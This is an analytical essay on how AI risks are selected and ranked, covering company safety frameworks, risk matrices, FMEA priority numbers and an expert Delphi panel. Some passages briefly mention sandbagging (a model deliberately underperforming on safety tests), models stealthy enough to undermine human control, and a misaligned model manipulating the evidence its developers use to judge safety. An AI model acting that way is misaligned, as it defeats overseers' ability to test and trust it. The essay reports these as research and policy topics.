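For each risk that they identify, signatories write scenarios, gather evidence, test the model, estimate the risk and decide whether it is acceptable.

The definition can exclude very serious harms. A signatory has to consider AI-generated sexual abuse images, because they are among the examples. But if offenders can already make such images with older and weaker models, the signatory could conclude that the risk isn't specific to advanced capabilities and leave it out, however harmful the images are.

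Naming four risks prevents a company from arguing that it need not assess them. The company decides which other risks to list, and if it is busy, it may well concentrate on the four it must assess. Even a named risk may lack good tests, since the six benchmarks that Prandi and colleagues examined had no questions on several abilities central to loss of control.

### Admission rules at three AI companies

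OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes an unusually explicit entry test. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), it fully tracks a capability only if the resulting risk meets five conditions:

1. **Plausible:** somebody can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
2. **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
3. **Severe:** the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.
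4. **Net new:** nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI.
5. **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people would feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure could put it right.

Biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement meet the framework's entry criteria. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. It was still applying the framework in August, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was about to release. At that level, the framework calls for OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards, so listing a risk can be very costly to the company.

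A risk has to meet every condition, so a high rating on one can't make up for failing another. Nuclear weapons are severe enough, but in 2025 OpenAI stopped fully tracking nuclear and radiological capabilities. It explained that nobody can fully study them outside a classified setting, and that anyone building a bomb also needs fissile material and specialised equipment. The severity condition would exclude a chatbot that contributed to 500 suicides. The "net new" condition would exclude a fraud that criminals could already run just as cheaply without AI. Gradual job losses would probably fail the last condition if governments could compensate for them.

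None of the conditions sets a minimum probability. Suppose one risk has a 10% chance each year of causing $50 billion in damage, and another has a 0.1% chance of causing $300 billion. The expected annual losses are $5 billion and $300 million. If neither would kill many people, the severity condition excludes the first risk and includes the second. OpenAI says it set a high threshold so that the most severe risks receive attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers lesser harms. A high threshold makes sense for a procedure that can stop a product launch, but it would be a strange way to divide a research budget.

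Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes a less formal process. Staff consider a wide range of risks, using internal taxonomies, their own expertise and outside research, and pick the areas where severe harm seems most likely. For each area they trace the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and work out the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to follow them. That set becomes a "critical capability level", which triggers further safeguards. The April 2026 version has such levels for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and the automation of AI research. It adds lower "tracked" levels for CBRN weapons and for models stealthy enough to undermine human control.

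Anthropic, the developer of Claude, keeps the narrowest list of the three. The July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and one concerns automated research in fields such as weapons, energy and AI itself. The policy has no general criteria for adding risks, but Anthropic has to explain in a Risk Report, every three to six months, how it decided which catastrophic risks to assess. By "catastrophic", it means harms on the scale of existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems.

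This policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls their absence from the core threats in the August 2026 report "odd, even now". He understands the argument that they are not catastrophic enough on their own but thinks that in practice Anthropic has to deal with them. Anthropic's advice to governments is closer to his view, since its proposed framework of obligations for AI developers prioritizes offensive cyber operations, along with biological weapons, loss of control and automated research.

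### The case of persuasion

Whether a capability passes an entry test depends heavily on who writes the test. Persuasion, for example, is a named risk under the EU code, has an exploratory threshold at Google DeepMind, and fails OpenAI's test.

| List | Rule for admission | Persuasion or manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | Four named risks, plus any others that fit the legal definition | Named, so signatories always assess it |
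| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | All five conditions | Excluded since April 2025 |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Foreseeable and material risks of severe harm, as defined for legal purposes | Named, but with no risk tiers |
| Google DeepMind | Areas where staff judge severe harm most likely | One exploratory capability level |
| Anthropic | Catastrophic risks that the company prioritises most | No threshold |

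OpenAI tracked persuasion until the 2025 revision. It said it dropped the category because persuasion risks do not fit its definition of severe harm and because many of them need society-wide solutions, such as labels that show where a video came from. It said it would instead rely on rules against using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and on investigating influence operations. According to Fortune (2025), safety experts were divided over the revised framework as a whole. Some praised its clearer categories and emphasis on emerging threats, while others were concerned.

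Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found the reasoning on persuasion "entirely unpersuasive". He accepts that society has to respond too, but denies that this relieves OpenAI of responsibility. He also points to the highest persuasion threshold in the earlier version of the framework, a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. This is a good objection, because somebody could use such a model on the people who guard a dangerous laboratory or command an army, and the framework's test requires only one plausible route to severe harm. The other thresholds also describe capabilities that models did not yet have, which weakens the possible reply that no model came close to this one. OpenAI could at least have made persuasion one of its "research categories", which are for risks that fail the test but need more study.

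OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European requirements, returns to manipulation and also covers the other three risks named by the EU. It uses a much lower bar for severe harm, which includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three risks but not for manipulation. It describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and argues that monitoring after release is often a better response than testing before it.

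A test with paid volunteers can't reproduce a real election, whereas a company that monitors its accounts may catch a real influence operation. But monitoring starts only after release, and the company sees what its users write but not whom they convince. Without tiers, it is also unclear what finding would lead OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards.

Google DeepMind drew a different conclusion from similar considerations. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a threshold for models that could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes contexts and so cause severe harm. Google DeepMind notes that such harm would develop relatively slowly and that society could defend itself. OpenAI treated the need for a response from society as a reason to take persuasion off its list, whereas Google DeepMind kept persuasion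 on its list and treated society's defences as a reason to avoid very costly security measures. Google DeepMind's approach seems better because the company still has to check whether its models are approaching the threshold.

Anthropic's narrower list does cover some manipulation. Its threshold for misaligned systems includes a model that manipulates how its developers train its successors or the evidence they use to judge safety. There is no equivalent threshold for a campaign to mislead voters. For risks outside the list, Anthropic refers more generally to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts.

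Company lists are therefore a poor guide to which risks need research. The "measurable" condition is particularly unhelpful to a funder, because the lack of a good test is often the best reason to fund a project. OpenAI recognises this in its research categories, which include sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms in safety tests. A foundation that copied OpenAI's tracked categories would leave out sandbagging, even though sandbagging could make the tests for every tracked category unreliable.

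### Multiplying ranks

Engineers who have used failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to list how a system could fail often rank the failures with a risk priority number:

*priority number = severity × occurrence × detection*

Each factor is scored from 1 to 10, so their product ranges from 1 to 1,000. A high detection score means existing checks would probably miss the failure. The detection score is a useful addition to severity and likelihood because it draws attention to failures that could continue unnoticed.

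The multiplication causes trouble. The table applies it to two failures of the AI agent that pays a company's suppliers, with invented figures.

| | Duplicate payment | Fake invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 4 (£500 lost) | 8 (£40,000 lost) |
| Occurrence | 8 (20 per 1,000 invoices) | 4 (1 per 1,000 invoices) |
| Detection | 5 (checks miss 20%) | 4 (checks miss 10%) |
| **Priority number** | **160** | **128** |
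| **Expected loss per 1,000 invoices** | **£2,000** | **£4,000** |

The company would fix duplicate payments first, although fake invoices cost it twice as much. The ranks only give an order. A rank of 8 means 80 times as much as a rank of 4 on this company's severity scale, and 20 times as much on its occurrence scale. Multiplying the ranks treats both differences as twofold, so they cancel out, and the small difference in detection decides which problem comes first.

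Multiplying the ranks would still give misleading scores if the scales were more regular. Suppose each step on a five-point scale stands for a tenfold increase, in both likelihood and severity. A risk with likelihood 1 and severity 5 then has the same expected loss as one with 3 and 3, because two steps down in likelihood cancel two steps up in severity. Adding the ranks correctly gives both risks a score of 6, whereas multiplying them gives the first a 5 and the second a 9.

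The priority number also looks more precise than it is. The 1,000 possible combinations of ranks produce only 120 distinct numbers, so very different failures can tie. A rare fatal failure (10 × 2 × 3) and a frequent nuisance (2 × 10 × 3) both score 60. In 2019 the American and German car industries' joint FMEA handbook replaced the number with tables that assign a high, medium or low priority to each combination of ranks and give severity the most weight. The tables prevent the worst ties, but people still have to judge which priority each combination should get.

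### A 5 × 5 matrix with AI entries

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. Users place each risk in a cell, and the cell's colour or score gives the risk's priority. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox analysed such grids mathematically in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) and found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, for example fewer than 10%. It can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, and sometimes gives the smaller risk the higher rating.

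Both problems appear in a simple example. Suppose a government uses these bands for the next year:

| Band | Likelihood | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.1% | Under £1 million |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | £1 million to £10 million |
| 3 | 1% to 10% | £10 million to £100 million |
| 4 | 10% to 50% | £100 million to £1 billion |
| 5 | Over 50% | Over £1 billion |

Officials multiply the two bands and call scores of up to 4 low, 5 to 12 medium, and 15 or more high. They then rate four entries from a catalogue of AI risks. The probabilities and losses are again invented, and the officials would normally see only the bands.

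| Entry | Chance | Loss | Likelihood × severity | Rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots leak medical records | 12% | £110 million | 4 × 4 = 16 | High | £13 million |
| An AI-assisted attack cuts power to a city | 9% | £900 million | 3 × 4 = 12 | Medium | £81 million |
| Trading agents cause a market crash | 0.2% | £2 billion | 2 × 5 = 10 | Medium | £4 million |
| Somebody starts a pandemic with an AI system's help | 0.5% | £500 billion | 2 × 5 = 10 | Medium | £2.5 billion |

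The market crash and the pandemic fall in the same cell, although the expected loss from the pandemic is 625 times as large. The main reason is that the top severity band has no upper limit, which is a common design but a bad one for AI risks. The officials could add more bands at the top, but this would not stop the leak from outranking the power cut, although the leak's expected loss is about a sixth as large. That error occurs because the leak is just above the lower edge of both its bands, while the power cut is just below the upper edge of both of its bands.

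This is a fairly good matrix. Cox proposed that, at a minimum, every risk in a top-rated cell should be larger than every risk in a bottom-rated one. The government's matrix meets this requirement, since low-rated risks have expected losses of at most £1 million and high-rated ones at least £5 million. But the medium rating covers everything from trivial losses to the pandemic. The deeper problem is that risks with the same expected loss lie along a curve, because a lower likelihood can offset a higher severity, and rectangular cells cannot follow a curve exactly.

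Cox also showed that a matrix can do worse than chance. Suppose likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1, and a two-by-two matrix divides each at 0.5. A risk is low if both values are under 0.5 and medium if only one is. Now suppose the more likely risks are less severe, so that the two values always add up to 0.75. A risk with values of 0.40 and 0.35 is rated low, though the product of its values is 0.14. A risk with values of 0.70 and 0.05 is rated medium, though the product is only 0.035. The matrix misorders every such pair of low and medium risks, while tossing a coin would order about half of them correctly.

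AI risk catalogues may come close to this pattern. Everyday harms such as biased answers and small frauds are common but each does limited damage, while the worst entries are rare or have never happened. A real catalogue would not follow Cox's line exactly, so not every matrix of AI risks is necessarily worse than useless. Still, the resemblance is a reason to check the numbers behind any two risks before choosing between them.

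Severity is also hard to place in one band when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose a cyberattack has a 90% chance of costing £20 million and a 10% chance of costing £5 billion. Three officials could agree on these figures and still choose different bands. One who pictures the typical attack chooses band 3, one who calculates the average, £518 million, chooses band 4, and one who pictures the worst case chooses band 5.

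The length of the catalogue also affects the ratings. If its compilers split the leak of medical records into ten entries, one for each kind of record, each might have a chance of about 1.2%. Each would then score 3 × 4 = 12, and the rating would fall from high to medium. Splitting a risk can therefore make the same danger look smaller in a matrix, although splitting a category tends to increase its share when people divide a budget.

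### What matrices are good for

Defenders of risk matrices usually claim less for them than Cox's tests demand. People filling in a matrix must state likelihood and severity separately, so they can see which of the two they disagree about. A group can complete one in an afternoon. If nobody knows a probability to within a factor of ten, an exact figure for expected loss may look more reliable than it is. The realistic alternative to a matrix may also be much worse, such as a manager setting priorities based on that morning's news.

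This is a good defence of rough triage. If the government in the example trusted the bands, it could safely set aside its low-rated entries and examine the rest closely, but it could not safely deal with the high-rated entries first and the medium ones only if money was left over. A grid is also less risky when its cells suggest types of response, as in the World Internet Conference's table of urgency and consequences, because nobody has to treat one cell as a larger quantity than another.

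Research supports the claim about discussion less than its popularity suggests. In *Further Thoughts on the Utility of Risk Matrices* (2013), David Ball and John Watt studied how people rated hazards in public leisure activities. Assessors gave the same hazard vastly different ratings, which stayed widely scattered even after long reflection. The differences reflected the assessors' beliefs and worldviews, which they rarely stated. A matrix might still start a useful conversation about those beliefs, but not if the group only averages its scores.

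*How People Understand Risk Matrices*, a 2022 paper by Holly Sutherland and colleagues, reports two online experiments with about 2,700 participants. Matrices did not always convey information better than plain text. Labels that showed the uneven steps between bands improved understanding, so a designer should print "£100 million to £1 billion" on the grid rather than "4". But the design changes did not alter participants' preference for reducing a risk's impact rather than its likelihood.

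Neither study shows whether organisations that use matrices make better decisions. Cox noted in 2008 that little research had rigorously tested this, and it remains the most important question about matrices. Researchers could test it by giving teams the same budget and the same simulated hazards, whose true probability and severity the researchers would know. Some teams would get a matrix, some a list of estimates with ranges, and some only written descriptions. The researchers could then compare how much harm each team prevented and how long each team took.

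### What a score would need to guide a budget

A score would first have to measure a quantity, such as expected deaths or losses over the next five years. "High" and "16" have no units, so nobody can tell how much more money a 16 deserves than a 12. Even if scores had units, a funder would need to decide how many pounds lost to fraud are as bad as one death or one wrongful arrest. If people can't agree on this, reporting separate totals for deaths, money and violations of rights is more honest than reporting one number.

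The total should also stay the same when somebody reorganises the list. If an entry with an expected loss of £13 million is split into ten kinds of medical record, each accounting for a tenth of the loss, the total is still £13 million. But the matrix total rises from 16 to 120, because one score of 16 becomes ten scores of 12. This test is easy to run on any scoring system before using it. Overlapping entries need a similar check, so that the total doesn't include the same deaths twice.

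Each estimate also needs a range. If the chance of the pandemic could be anywhere from 0.01% to 5%, its expected loss is between £50 million and £25 billion. At the bottom of that range, it is a smaller risk than the power cut. The range would show the funder that the ranking of the two risks depends on the probability of the pandemic, which nobody has established.

Even a perfect measure of risk would leave out how much spending reduces it. Suppose £2 million would reduce the expected loss from the power cut by 10%, or about £8 million, and the same amount spent on protecting medical records would reduce the expected loss from leaks by 80%, or about £10.5 million. Of these two, the money should go to the smaller risk. If a third project, on detecting stolen passwords, cut both losses by 15%, it would save about £14 million, more than either of the others, but a list that ranks risks one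 at a time would not include it.

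## What expert panels can and cannot rank

Nobody has measured the probability of most AI risks, so an organisation that wants to score them usually has to ask experts. The fullest attempt so far is probably the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues. Readers can use its results to sort AI risks into rough groups, but not to rank the worst ones. Some of the "catastrophes" it covers may also be milder than readers would expect from the word.

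### How the panel worked

Saeri and colleagues recruited 272 people from 37 countries. Each had at least two years' experience in a relevant job or had made three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance. Some were invited, some were referred by colleagues, and others volunteered. About 45% worked at universities, and nine people at frontier AI companies.

In September 2025 participants picked the categories they knew about from the 24 in the MIT AI Risk Repository and rated only those, so 34 people rated environmental harm and 163 rated lack of transparency. For each category they spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this once for "business as usual", with no new AI-specific safeguards, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which organisations and governments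 make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

Suppose an expert divides 100 points among five severity levels for fraud, giving 5, 15, 40, 30 and 10 points to levels 1 through 5. The expert is putting the chance of catastrophe, level 5, at 10%. The mean severity is (5 × 1 + 15 × 2 + 40 × 3 + 30 × 4 + 10 × 5) ÷ 100, or 3.25.

In October and November, participants saw the group's answers, other people's comments and AI-generated summaries of those comments, and could change their ratings. The forms already contained their earlier answers, which saved time but may have discouraged changes. In all, 214 people completed the three rounds.

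Under business as usual, the average chance of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 categories. These five had the highest mean severity:

| Category | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% |
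| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% |

With pragmatic mitigations, five categories stayed above 10%. Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm were each at 12%, while centralisation of power and the combined category of inequality and unemployment were each at 11%. No category fell below 5%. Saeri and colleagues kept their description of the mitigations short to avoid steering the answers, and they acknowledge that participants may have imagined quite different policies.

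The percentages are average probabilities, since participants spread their points over all five levels, but they are easy to misread as shares of experts. The headline of International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) reported the figure for dangerous capabilities as "one in five" scientists. Even MIT's *Delphi findings*, a page of interactive charts, describes its bars as the percentage "who chose Catastrophic". If three-quarters of the experts gave a category a 2% chance of catastrophe and the rest gave it 40%, the average would be 11.5%, even though most of them thought catastrophe very unlikely. Saeri and colleagues report that participants did "diverge sharply" on catastrophic outcomes, so showing medians next to the averages would help.

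### Telling the risks apart

A funder can learn almost nothing from the order of the top five categories by mean severity. First and fifth place differ by 0.05 points, the same change as moving 5 of the 100 points an expert assigns up one severity level. Pragmatic mitigations lowered the severity of each category by 0.36 to 0.53 points, at least seven times as much.

The risks differ somewhat more clearly in their chances of catastrophe. The intervals for dangerous capabilities and false information barely overlap. If the two averages were independent, their difference would be about 2.6 standard errors, so it is probably real. Mean severity hides this difference because it treats the steps between levels as equal, although most of them raise the financial threshold a hundredfold. If every catastrophe cost $100 billion, the expected loss from catastrophes would be $21.5 billion for dangerous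 capabilities and $12.8 billion for false information. Lesser harms would add a few billion dollars at most.

Comparing categories is also difficult because different people rated them. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may be especially worried about their own subjects. If all specialists overrated their subjects equally, the ranking would not change, but nobody has established that the 34 people who rated environmental harm overrate it as much as the 120 who rated dangerous capabilities overrate theirs.

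One question avoided this problem by showing every participant all 24 categories and asking them to choose up to three that concerned them most. Participants chose weapons and cyberattacks most often (26.8%), followed by centralisation of power (23.5%). If everyone had picked three at random, about 12.5% would have chosen each category.

Overreliance on AI ranked 8th by concern but 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside people's own fields may have come to mind easily, or that participants cared about harms the severity scale does not fully capture. The second explanation seems plausible because the scale covers ten areas of harm but not emotional dependence or loss of judgement. One participant worried that overreliance "evolves silently and becomes self-reinforcing", but would have had trouble finding a level on the scale that fit that harm.

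The result of the vote also depends on how the categories divide the subject. Disinformation and influence received 22.1%, and loss of consensus reality (people no longer agreeing on basic facts) received 21.6%. A single category combining them would have received between 22.1% and 43.7%, depending on how many people chose both, and might well have come first.

Participants agreed more about who is vulnerable than about how bad the harm would be. Consensus required, among other things, that at least 90% of answers fall within one point of the median. Participants reached it for 81% of the combinations of risk and group with a median of "extremely vulnerable", but for only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". They mostly agreed that AI users and the public are highly vulnerable and that providers of computing and data are much less so. A regulator could rely more on that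 contrast than on the order of the top five risks.

### What 18 chances of 10% add up to

If 18 categories each have at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030, the expected number that reach it is at least 18 × 0.10, or 1.8, whether or not the risks are independent. Using the published figures for the top five and adding 5% for each of the six categories outside the 18 raises the minimum to about 2.5.

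MIT Sloan's press release for the study, *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), warns against combining the probabilities into one overall figure, because the categories overlap and the scenarios may interact. This warning is correct for the chance of at least one catastrophe. Eighteen independent chances of 10% would give an overall chance of 85%, but the overall chance could be as low as 21.5% if the other catastrophes happened only alongside one from dangerous capabilities. The expected number of categories in which a catastrophe occurs does not have this problem, though it counts categories rather than separate events.

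The experts forecast a startling average of about two catastrophic risk categories within five years. They may be right, but overlap between categories, loose thresholds for catastrophe and overestimation could each explain part of that number.

Risk categories overlap. A single pandemic started with an AI system's help could count under dangerous capabilities, weapons, competitive dynamics and governance failure. If each catastrophe counted under four categories, an expected 1.8 categories with a catastrophe would mean only 0.45 expected events. Participants also disagreed about how to rate causes of other harms. One gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe because it leads to other harms. Another gave lack of transparency a low chance of harm because its consequences belong under other headings. Both approaches are sensible, but they produce very different ratings for the same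 kind of entry.

The threshold for a catastrophe, a loss of $100 billion over five years, was loose. That averages $20 billion a year, and one participant wrote that AI-assisted financial scams already exceeded this. Another pointed out that if a million software engineers who each earned $100,000 were out of work for a year, they would lose $100 billion, which would count as a catastrophe even if society as a whole were flourishing.

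MIT FutureTech, the research group that led the study with the University of Queensland, also told participants to use the highest applicable level if several kinds of harm were possible. A catastrophe in any one of the ten areas was enough for a risk to be rated catastrophic, and considering more areas could raise a rating but never lower it.

The scale also has a gap between "severe" losses, which end at $10 billion, and "catastrophic" ones, which begin at $100 billion. One participant asked where to put losses in between, and anyone who rounded up would have recorded a $20 billion loss as catastrophic. Saeri and colleagues created the gap when they raised the catastrophic threshold from $10 billion, after people testing the survey said it was too low. They decided against a sixth level because it would require too much effort for the precision it added. They also accept that small changes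 to the scale could move individual categories across the 10% line.

Expert panels may overestimate risks. Saeri and colleagues note that their participants specialize in AI risk but have no record of accurate forecasting, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried.

The five answer boxes could also have raised the estimates. The following calculation is an illustration, not a finding of the study. Suppose an expert believes the chance of catastrophe is 2% but leans towards splitting the probability equally among the boxes, at 20% each. If the equal split gets a weight of 0.3, the expert reports 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 2%, or 7.4%. With a weight of 0.45, the expert reports 10.1%, which is above the threshold that made headlines.

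Nobody has measured this drift in the panel, and some members clearly resisted it. One put 0.1% on each of the two lowest levels for disinformation. The organisers could measure the drift by splitting the top box in two for a random half of the participants.

Neil Thompson, one of the study's authors, told MIT Sloan that the nuclear power and aviation industries would consider risks at this level "intolerable". Engineers in those industries can draw on component tests and operating records, whereas Saeri and colleagues describe their own figures as expert belief "rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". Thompson's comparison still has some merit. Even if the estimate for dangerous capabilities were ten times too high, a 2% chance of more than a million deaths within five years would be alarming, though a 2% chance of $100 billion in lost wages would be much less so. The published averages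 do not show which of these outcomes the experts had in mind.

### One scale for deaths, money and rights

Participants needed a common scale to compare a pandemic with a loss of privacy. The table shows part of the one they used.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democracy | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Substantial** | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression | A breach affecting up to 1 million people |
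| **Severe** | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | An authoritarian takeover | A breach affecting more than 1 million people |
| **Catastrophic** | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse or permanent authoritarian rule | A total surveillance state or global loss of privacy |

On this scale, a leak of two million people's data can be as severe as 500,000 deaths. The implied value of a life also changes from level to level. Dividing the financial threshold for a catastrophe by the number of deaths gives $100,000 per death. The same calculation with the upper limits of the lower levels gives $10,000 per death for "severe" and about $1 million per casualty for "substantial".

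Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes a dashboard that equates 100,000 deaths with $220 billion in damage, or $2.2 million per death. At that rate, a million deaths would equal $2.2 trillion in damage, 22 times the panel's financial threshold. An expert on the panel who thought mainly about money therefore had a much lower threshold for catastrophe than one who thought about deaths.

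Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not be equivalent across areas, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They say they needed some scale, adapted the best one they could find, and had six experts test it. They propose a separate Delphi study to agree on a better one. An agreed scale would make the comparisons more consistent, but people who disagree about how many dollars a life is worth might still disagree after three Delphi rounds.

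AI welfare did not fit the scale, because none of the ten areas covered harm to AI systems. The 48 people who rated it were told to use the column for human and civil rights and "adjust for AI systems where appropriate". They interpreted the question differently. One was more than 99.999% sure that there was no such risk, but thought that if AI systems could suffer, the suffering might quickly exceed that of all factory farming. A five-level scale can't represent that view, because a million deaths and something vastly worse both fall in the top level. Another rater mainly worried that people might make harmful decisions after wrongly concluding that AI systems have welfare.

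Saeri and colleagues therefore left AI welfare out of their main charts. But they still included it in their statement that all 24 categories have at least a 5% chance of catastrophe. Excluding it from both would have been more consistent.

### Harm compared with what

A participant in the study asked whether harm meant all the harm connected with an AI system or only the extra harm compared with a world without it. The example was a formula that estimates kidney function. Some versions overestimate it in certain groups of patients, who may then miss out on transplants and die. The best alternative might be an expensive blood test that the same patients' insurance doesn't cover. Some of them would then miss out on transplants without the formula too, so the extra harm from using it would be smaller than the total.

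Vasco Grilo raised a similar problem in a comment on Slattery's post *Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), which announced the study. Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk instead of just AI. If they barely changed, Grilo wrote, perhaps AI "simply became associated with" the risks, without increasing them, as people built it into everything.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, experts gave a 4.2% chance that some catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, and a 2% chance that AI would cause one. The corresponding forecasts from an ensemble of four leading AI models were 8.5% and 6%. AI accounts for roughly half or more of the risk in both sets of forecasts, which is some evidence that it is more than a new label for old dangers, at least for disasters this large.

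A catastrophe caused by AI may not add to the total, since a terrorist who used a chatbot might have succeeded without it. AI could also prevent some catastrophes, for example by speeding up vaccine development. A panel could deal with both problems by estimating the total risk twice, once for the future it expects and once for a world in which AI stays at its present level. If it gave a 30% chance of $100 billion in fraud losses in the first case and 25% in the second, AI would add 5 percentage points. The second estimate would be hard, but participants who tried to isolate AI's effect were already making it implicitly.

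### Experts and forecasters

Saeri and colleagues cite research showing that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than do superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. The forecasts below concern different events, so the enormous gap between the figures is not a direct comparison of the two groups.

| Source | Event | Chance by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
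| Saeri and colleagues' panel | More than a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm from dangerous capabilities | 21.5% |
| Earlier forecasting tournaments, as Saeri and colleagues report them | Much larger catastrophes, such as 800 million deaths | 0.01% to 0.35% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | An AI-related catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity | 0.3% |
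| Forecasting Research Institute's four AI models | The same, with AI as the direct cause | 0.47% |

The 0.3% comes from experts, not superforecasters, so the difference in events probably explains much of the gap. A disaster that kills a million people is far more likely than one that kills 800 million, and the Delphi panel could also count purely financial losses. These figures don't show how much of the gap would remain if both groups answered the same question.

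Saeri and colleagues say their results agree with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", which is weak reassurance because an order of magnitude is the difference between 2% and 20%. The question they cite from the forecasting platform Metaculus is whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses, while the panel's thresholds were 1 million deaths and $100 billion.

They also defend their choice of specialists by arguing that comparing 24 technical categories takes knowledge that general forecasters lack. That is reasonable, but it supports using specialists to explain and compare the risks more than to supply the final probabilities. Organisers could give the specialists' reasons to people with good forecasting records and have both groups estimate the probability of the same events.

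The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey that put the same questions to AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The questions covered the chance of a smaller AI disaster and the financial losses from cybercrime, among other topics. Researchers can later compare a forecast of cybercrime losses with the recorded total, even if the records are incomplete. It would be much harder to establish in 2030 whether "competitive dynamics" had caused a catastrophe.

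Estimates of AI risk also go out of date quickly. The Delphi panel gave its last answers in November 2025, and AI has advanced a great deal since then. The four AI models in the table made their forecasts in September 2026. The forecast for an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42 when each model assumed that progress over the following six months would be faster than it expected. A ministry using the Delphi results today should at least ask some of the same experts what they would change.

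### Other ways to ask a panel

For the US Environmental Protection Agency's 1987 report *Unfinished Business*, about 75 of the agency's managers and experts ranked 31 environmental problems separately for cancer, other health effects, damage to ecosystems, and effects on welfare such as property damage, so they didn't have to weigh these harms against each other on a single scale. They found that the agency's priorities matched public opinion more closely than they matched the group's own estimates of risk. For example, the group rated indoor radon as a high risk that received little effort, and hazardous waste sites as a lower risk that received a lot.

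Separate rankings would suit AI risks too, but somebody would still have to combine them to set one budget.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed a method for ranking risks, described in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)* (Florig, Morgan and colleagues, 2001). The paper criticised earlier exercises for using inconsistent categories and for not checking whether their rankings were valid or reproducible. Participants in their method read descriptions that cover the same attributes for every risk, such as the expected number of deaths and how uncertain that number is. They first rank the risks by overall judgement. They then say how much each attribute matters, and the researchers calculate a second ranking from their answers. If the two rankings differ, participants can look for the reason, discuss it in a group and revise their rankings.

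Morgan, DeKay and colleagues (2001), in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)*, tested this with 218 risk managers, who ranked health and safety risks at an imaginary school. The two kinds of ranking were fairly consistent, and different individuals and groups produced similar lists even when they disagreed about the importance of the attributes. This is encouraging for panels whose members have different values. Consistency and agreement were lower for a set of risks the researchers call "high-variance".

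The findings have held up reasonably well elsewhere. *Evaluating an analytic-deliberative method for ranking environmental risks* reports that Chinese participants agreed more as the exercise went on, and that cultural differences did not substantially affect how well the method worked. *Comparing Homeland Security Risks Using a Deliberative Risk Ranking Methodology* (2013) applied the method to disasters, terrorism and accidents, which differ about as much as AI risks do, and found enough consistency and agreement to recommend it for such comparisons.

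However, a group can agree on a wrong ranking. An AI panel would also have less data than the school's managers had. Accident statistics can show roughly how many children die in school bus crashes, but a description of AI-assisted bioterrorism would have to give a disputed range for the most important attribute. As a result, participants might agree less, or agree only because they had all read the same guess.

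A ranking also doesn't show how far apart the items are. *Augmenting the deliberative method for ranking risks* describes this problem at the US Department of Homeland Security, where officials wanted to know which threats clearly stood out from the rest. They considered the analytic hierarchy process, in which people usually compare items two at a time and say how much more important one is than the other, but did not have time for it.

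Simpler pairwise comparisons take less effort. Each participant sees two risks and picks the worse one. A standard way to combine the answers, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each risk a strength *s* so that:

*share of people who pick A over B = s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B))*

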